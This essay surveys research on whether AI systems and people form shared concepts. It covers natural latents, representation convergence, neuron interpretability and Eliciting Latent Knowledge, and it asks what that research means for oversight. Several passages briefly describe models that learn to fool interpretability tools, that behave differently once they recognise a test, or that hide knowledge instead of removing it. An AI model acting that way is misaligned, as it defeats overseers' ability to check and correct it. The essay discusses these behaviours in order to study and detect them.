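Many separate cultures have arrived at something like the concept of water, a substance that flows, freezes and is good to drink. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses this example to raise the question of why people who have never met often form concepts they can recognise in each other. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, offers an answer that would also apply to machines. Most details of a physical system have no effect far away. In a box of gas, for example, collisions between molecules soon scramble the details of their motion, leaving only the total energy, the volume and the number of molecules. Any learner that has to predict how gases behave therefore has a reason to find these three quantities.

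Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims: that short summaries like this exist for most physical systems, that they are the concepts people use, and that many kinds of learner converge on them. He hoped to build a tool that would find the abstractions in any environment, which he called an "abstraction thermometer", and then to check whether its output matched human concepts.

In later work, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, showed when one learner's concept must translate into another's. Take two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two distant parts of a gas. Each learner has a hidden variable Λ that accounts for everything the observations have in common:

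P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

Now suppose that either observation is also enough to work out one learner's Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Temperature meets both conditions in a gas at equilibrium, because either part of the gas reveals it and the parts share no other information. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. They prove that it is a function of whatever variable the other learner uses, provided that both learners make the same predictions about the observations. This holds because the other learner's variable has to capture everything the two observations share, and a natural latent contains only what they share. No weaker condition gives the same guarantee, because the other learner could use either observation, X₁ or X₂, as its variable, and Λ has to be readable from whichever it uses.

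The theorem tolerates some error. Suppose a person describes a coin by its exact bias, while a machine records only whether most of 1,000 flips came up heads. If every bias was equally likely, two batches of 1,000 flips will have the same majority about 98 percent of the time. The machine's concept therefore nearly meets the second condition, and the person can translate it, but the machine can't recover the exact bias from that concept.

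The theorem is of limited use for oversight because it covers only observations on which people and the system agree, while a superhuman system is useful because its predictions differ from ours. It also shows that a translation exists without showing how to find it, and the translation might be far too complicated for a linear probe or a person. Even material, the clearest human concept in AlphaZero, doesn't seem to meet the theorem's conditions. Two positions ten moves apart often have the same material, but they also tend to have similar pawn structures, so knowing the material doesn't make the positions independent. People and AlphaZero share the concept anyway. The theorem therefore explains some shared concepts but not many others, and it doesn't address the order in which anyone finds them.

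### Whether networks converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, they converge on one statistical picture of the world, even if one learns from images and another from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that they test this by checking whether different models place the same items close together.

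One way to do this is to count shared neighbours. Give 1,000 photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each item, list the ten others with the most similar activations in each model, and see how many are on both lists. Unrelated models would share about 1 percent. Another measure, centered kernel alignment or CKA, uses the similarities between all pairs of items. If Kᵢⱼ and Lᵢⱼ are the similarities of items i and j in the two models, after subtracting averages,

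CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

Large networks can score well on CKA even if they have nothing in common. For unrelated random activations, with d numbers for each of n items, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 items, that is 0.09 for networks 100 numbers wide and 0.80 for networks 4,000 wide. Depth can also inflate a score if researchers report the best match between any two layers, because two 12-layer networks have 144 possible layer pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

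Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both effects in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They shuffled the items to break the match across models, recomputed the scores, and used the results as a baseline. After this correction, the convergence on global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which items were neighbours, including across images and text, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

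Their correction may have removed too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that global convergence can disappear because the baseline is applied to the best match over many layers, so whether it exists remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in whether they are local or global.

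*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, November 2026) reported that a Stanford group had related the neurons of different language models by a simple rotation and scaling. Such a map preserves relative distances, so a close fit would be evidence of the global agreement that Gröger and colleagues failed to find. But "validated" is too strong, because language models all learn from human writing, much of it the same, and would resemble each other to some degree even if the world allowed many equally good sets of concepts. Photographs are not neutral either, because people choose what to photograph.

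Part of the similarity between models doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, found that networks with random weights resembled each other more than trained ones did. Similarity among trained models was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer, and was greatest on hard problems, where reasoning failed. This is discouraging for oversight, because an overseer mostly needs to understand the later steps that produce a decision.

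*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also disputes the philosophical conclusion that converging models have found a single underlying reality. Two models can converge because of accidental correlations, and even a real match wouldn't prove that conclusion. The paper suggests studying what models do with their representations in particular tasks. AlphaZero's piece values are better evidence for convergence than any similarity between two language models, but they concern only one game, whose rules people invented.

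### Clearer, then stranger

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, expected something different. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes his reasoning. In his view, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled versions. As models improve further, their concepts get clearer, up to about human level. Beyond that, Olah conjectured, the concepts stay clear but become increasingly alien.

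Olah's evidence for the rising part of the curve came from image recognition, where the stronger network InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He had no comparable evidence for the decline. When a reader asked in the comments on Hubinger's post where AlphaGo Zero would fall on the curve, Olah offered only "wild speculation". He guessed that it must have concepts human players lacked, and hoped that people could still learn them with effort. In his view, alien concepts take more and more work to understand, with no sharp point at which understanding becomes impossible. Hubinger thought that even this decline might depend on the overseer, and that one with AI assistance might be able to understand systems for longer as they grew stronger.

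Daniel Filan, reviewing the post a year later, found the evidence weak. He argued that a network's concepts can be simple and still be hard to recover, just as neuroscientists struggle to read ordinary human concepts from a brain. He pointed out that Go players had learned a great deal from watching programs play, but apparently nothing from looking inside them. He suggested the late endgame as a test because mathematicians have an exact theory of it, so researchers could check whether a program implements that theory.

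The results from games only partly fit the conjecture. Some of Stockfish's concepts became harder to read from AlphaZero late in training, as one would expect if the network was replacing human formulas with its own. But superhuman Go programs misjudge encircled groups, so a system can play far above human level and still lack a clear version of an elementary concept. Overall playing strength is probably too coarse a measure to predict how clearly a system represents human concepts. One could test the conjecture more directly by measuring how much of AlphaZero's evaluation a fixed list of human concepts explains at each checkpoint. If Olah is right, that share should rise until the program plays about as well as strong humans and then fall.

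### Translating between two models of the world

Traditional navigators in the Caroline Islands, in the western Pacific, tracked a voyage by picturing a third island to one side of their route and following its apparent movement beneath the stars. Some Western researchers thought this island was a refuge in case of trouble, although it didn't have to exist. Although people in both traditions were human and could get a boat to its destination, they had great difficulty understanding each other's concepts.

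*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) describes the machine version of this problem. In its example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the system's activations may register the theft while the people watching the screen see nothing wrong. The goal is to train a "reporter", an addition to the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

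The reporter could learn either to translate what the network has worked out or to predict what a person watching the screen would believe. Both methods give the same answer wherever people can judge it correctly, so training on such questions would not favour translation, however many there were. The methods give different answers only when people are wrong, which is when people need the reporter.

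Shared concepts would help most here. If the network represents the diamond much as people do, a translator is a simple function, and training may well find it. If the network's model of the vault has no single part that corresponds to a diamond, predicting human beliefs may be simpler than translating, and training would then favour the wrong reporter. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem might establish that a translation exists in a particular case, but that wouldn't guarantee that training finds it.

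### What the training order can still tell an overseer

A system that learns in the human order can go on to acquire concepts that people lack. AlphaZero relied on material early, like a beginner, and later found things that world champions missed. ELF OpenGo learned ladders long after a beginner would, but eventually handled most of them. So the order of learning is a poor guide to whether an overseer will understand the finished system. To understand it, overseers need to be able to identify the concepts behind a decision, check that the decision depends on them, and learn any that are new.

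Reading, checking and learning a system's concepts are each hard to do completely. Suppose a decision depends on ten concepts and an overseer has a 90 percent chance of reading each one. If the chances are independent, she will read all ten only about 35 percent of the time. She can change the activations to test whether a concept affects the output, but this won't reveal a concept nobody thought to look for. The study of learning with four grandmasters is encouraging, but it tested only concepts that another network had already learned.

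The order in which models learn concepts during training could still help an overseer decide what to check first. If earlier models of the same design reliably learned certain concepts by a given level of ability, she could start with those and treat any that were missing as a warning. Checking a list of ordinary Go concepts would have revealed ELF OpenGo's trouble with ladders, but probably not the problem with encircled groups, because the list would include counting liberties but not counting them around a ring.

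The order in which models learn concepts could also give early warnings. If models always learned to recognise a test situation some time before they started behaving differently in one, developers who found the first ability at a checkpoint could stop and investigate before the second appeared. They would need many training runs to trust such a pattern, but laboratories rarely repeat their largest runs. If one concept came before another in all of 20 independent runs, the chance of the reverse order in the next run could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With only three runs, as in the journal version of the AlphaZero study, it could be as high as 63 percent.

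The order in which a system learns concepts might help researchers narrow down what a concept that people don't have means. If the new concept becomes readable soon after two familiar ones, or only in training runs where they appear, it may be a combination of them. Researchers would still have to test that by changing the familiar concepts and seeing whether the new one changes too.

### New words for machine concepts

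Once researchers find an unfamiliar concept in a network, they need a way to talk about it. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people should coin new words. Existing words carry human meanings, so people can easily assume that a network's concept matches the nearest human one. A good new word would be general enough to reuse but specific enough to convey precise information.

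The researchers demonstrated the idea by teaching language models new words for things people want the models to do. They kept each model's existing weights fixed, added one word to its vocabulary, and adjusted only the numbers that represent that word until prompts containing it had the intended effect. One new word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied. Because nothing else in the model changes, the new word can only work through abilities the model already has.

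People learning a machine's concept can't acquire a word for it by adjusting a few numbers, as a model can. A name may be what they need least, since the grandmasters improved without one.

People and an AI system can also use the same word with different meanings. A Go player's and KataGo's judgments about which groups are "safe" would match in nearly every ordinary game, and a new word taught from those games would seem to mean the same thing for both. The difference would appear only when someone built a ring of stones. Any new word therefore needs testing on strange cases as well as typical ones, ideally cases that an opponent has chosen to expose a difference in meaning.

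### Neurons that people can read

For years, networks seemed hard to read even at the level of a neuron, a single unit inside a layer whose activation is one number. Researchers had found neurons that responded to unrelated things, most famously one that reacted to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. If so, people can't read the neurons directly and must first train a second model to separate the concepts.

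Cammarata argued in October 2026 that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped find the original evidence for superposition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. It estimates that about 90 percent of these halves in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable, by its most generous measure. The new figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend on what counts as one job.

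Many of the puzzling neurons made sense in light of how they had developed. One started by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These triggers look unrelated in the finished network, but successive checkpoints show how each grew out of the last. Here the training order helps people understand a concept, whether or not it resembles the order in which people learned concepts.

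The essay also challenges part of Olah's curve. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them legible at every size. The small networks' concepts were coarser but not muddled. For example, a small network had one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had several for particular kinds. If that holds generally, the confusing middle stage came from design flaws in early networks, not a lack of capacity. Image classifiers of this kind can't settle whether concepts turn alien above human level.

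Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers in an Anthropic programme, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in a Llama model helps produce the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about the Gospel of John. The label "adds John" is accurate in both cases, but an overseer couldn't tell from it whether the model was discussing scripture or breaking into an account. To find out, she would have to read the neuron together with others.

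*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people or models can describe neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the specialised parts of one Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Monitoring is harder than this test. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the description is wrong 5 percent of the time in either direction, only about one alarm in 50 will be real.

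The number of neurons is a problem too. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9 percent to 23 open models and counted the neurons each model needed for a single token.

| Model family | Smallest and largest model (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
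| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. If 3 percent of the neurons were unexplained, the largest Qwen3 model in the table would use about 5,600 unexplained ones for every token. This doesn't contradict Cammarata, since a neuron can be readable even if the model uses thousands of others with it. But it means an overseer will need software to do most of the reading, and a way to check that software.

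Readable neurons already have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. In models that others had trained to forget hazardous knowledge, neurons helped show that most of the training methods had apparently hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

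Critics dispute how much these findings reveal. In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) argue that interpretability researchers mistake statistical artefacts for real things inside the network. Tests that switch neurons off partly answer this criticism by showing that a neuron affects the output, but they don't prove that the human label describes it correctly. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the findings hold for those laboratories' private models.

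More importantly, these neurons belong to models trained on human writing and photographs, so they don't show that a self-taught system would have concepts people recognise. Repeating the neuron studies on Leela at successive checkpoints would be more informative, especially if researchers compared neurons that formed before Leela reached human strength with those that formed after.

### From king safety to honesty

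Davidmanheim (2025) observes in *Davidmanheim's Shortform* that people can mostly follow AlphaZero's games because superhuman chess is still chess, but suspects that this depends on the subject. Chess has a small board, fixed rules and an undisputed result. Researchers can use a formula to label 100,000 positions for material, but they have no such formula for honesty or harm.

People and language models seem to differ more over abstract concepts of this kind. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the properties that people and 21 models associate with abstract words, sorted into categories such as social and sensory. The best models had a correlation of only about 0.33 with people, compared with 0.91 between groups of people. Larger models were not reliably closer to people. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) reported somewhat more encouraging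 results for 213 emotion words, such as "dread" and "love". Models trained to follow instructions matched people better, as did models with wider layers. The studies measured different things, so both findings can be true. Neither study shows whether a model's concept of honesty would match ours in situations where a mismatch would matter.

To build a probe for honesty, researchers need examples in which they know what the model believes, but they usually have only statements that people know to be true or false. A probe fitted to those statements may detect either truth or what people would say is true, the same problem as with the reporter in the vault. Training can also make probes less reliable. Hubinger's account of Olah's views includes the warning that if developers reward a model for looking right in their interpretability tools, it may learn to fool the tools. AlphaZero's training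 did not reward it for how it looked to a probe for king safety, so it had no such incentive.

Chess could at least be used to test the reporter problem. Computers have worked out the exact result of every position with seven pieces or fewer, and amateurs misjudge many of them. Researchers could train a reporter on positions that amateurs judge correctly, then test it on positions that amateurs get wrong. If its answers matched the exact results, it would have learned to translate the information in the network, whereas if they matched the amateurs' mistakes, it would have learned to imitate people. A failure in such a simple setting would be a bad sign for using the same training to get honest answers, though a success would not prove that it works for that purpose.

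The concept of harm raises a further difficulty because people sometimes have to revise it. American law had long held that landowners owned the air above their land without limit, which would have made every flight over private land a trespass. In 1946 the Supreme Court rejected that rule, though it sided with a farming couple whose chickens had died of fright beneath low-flying military planes. The new boundary depended on how people weighed air travel against the farmers' losses, so nobody could have found it by examining the old concept more closely. An AI system may propose plans that raise similar questions, and people would still have to decide what counts as harm even if they could translate the system's concepts perfectly.
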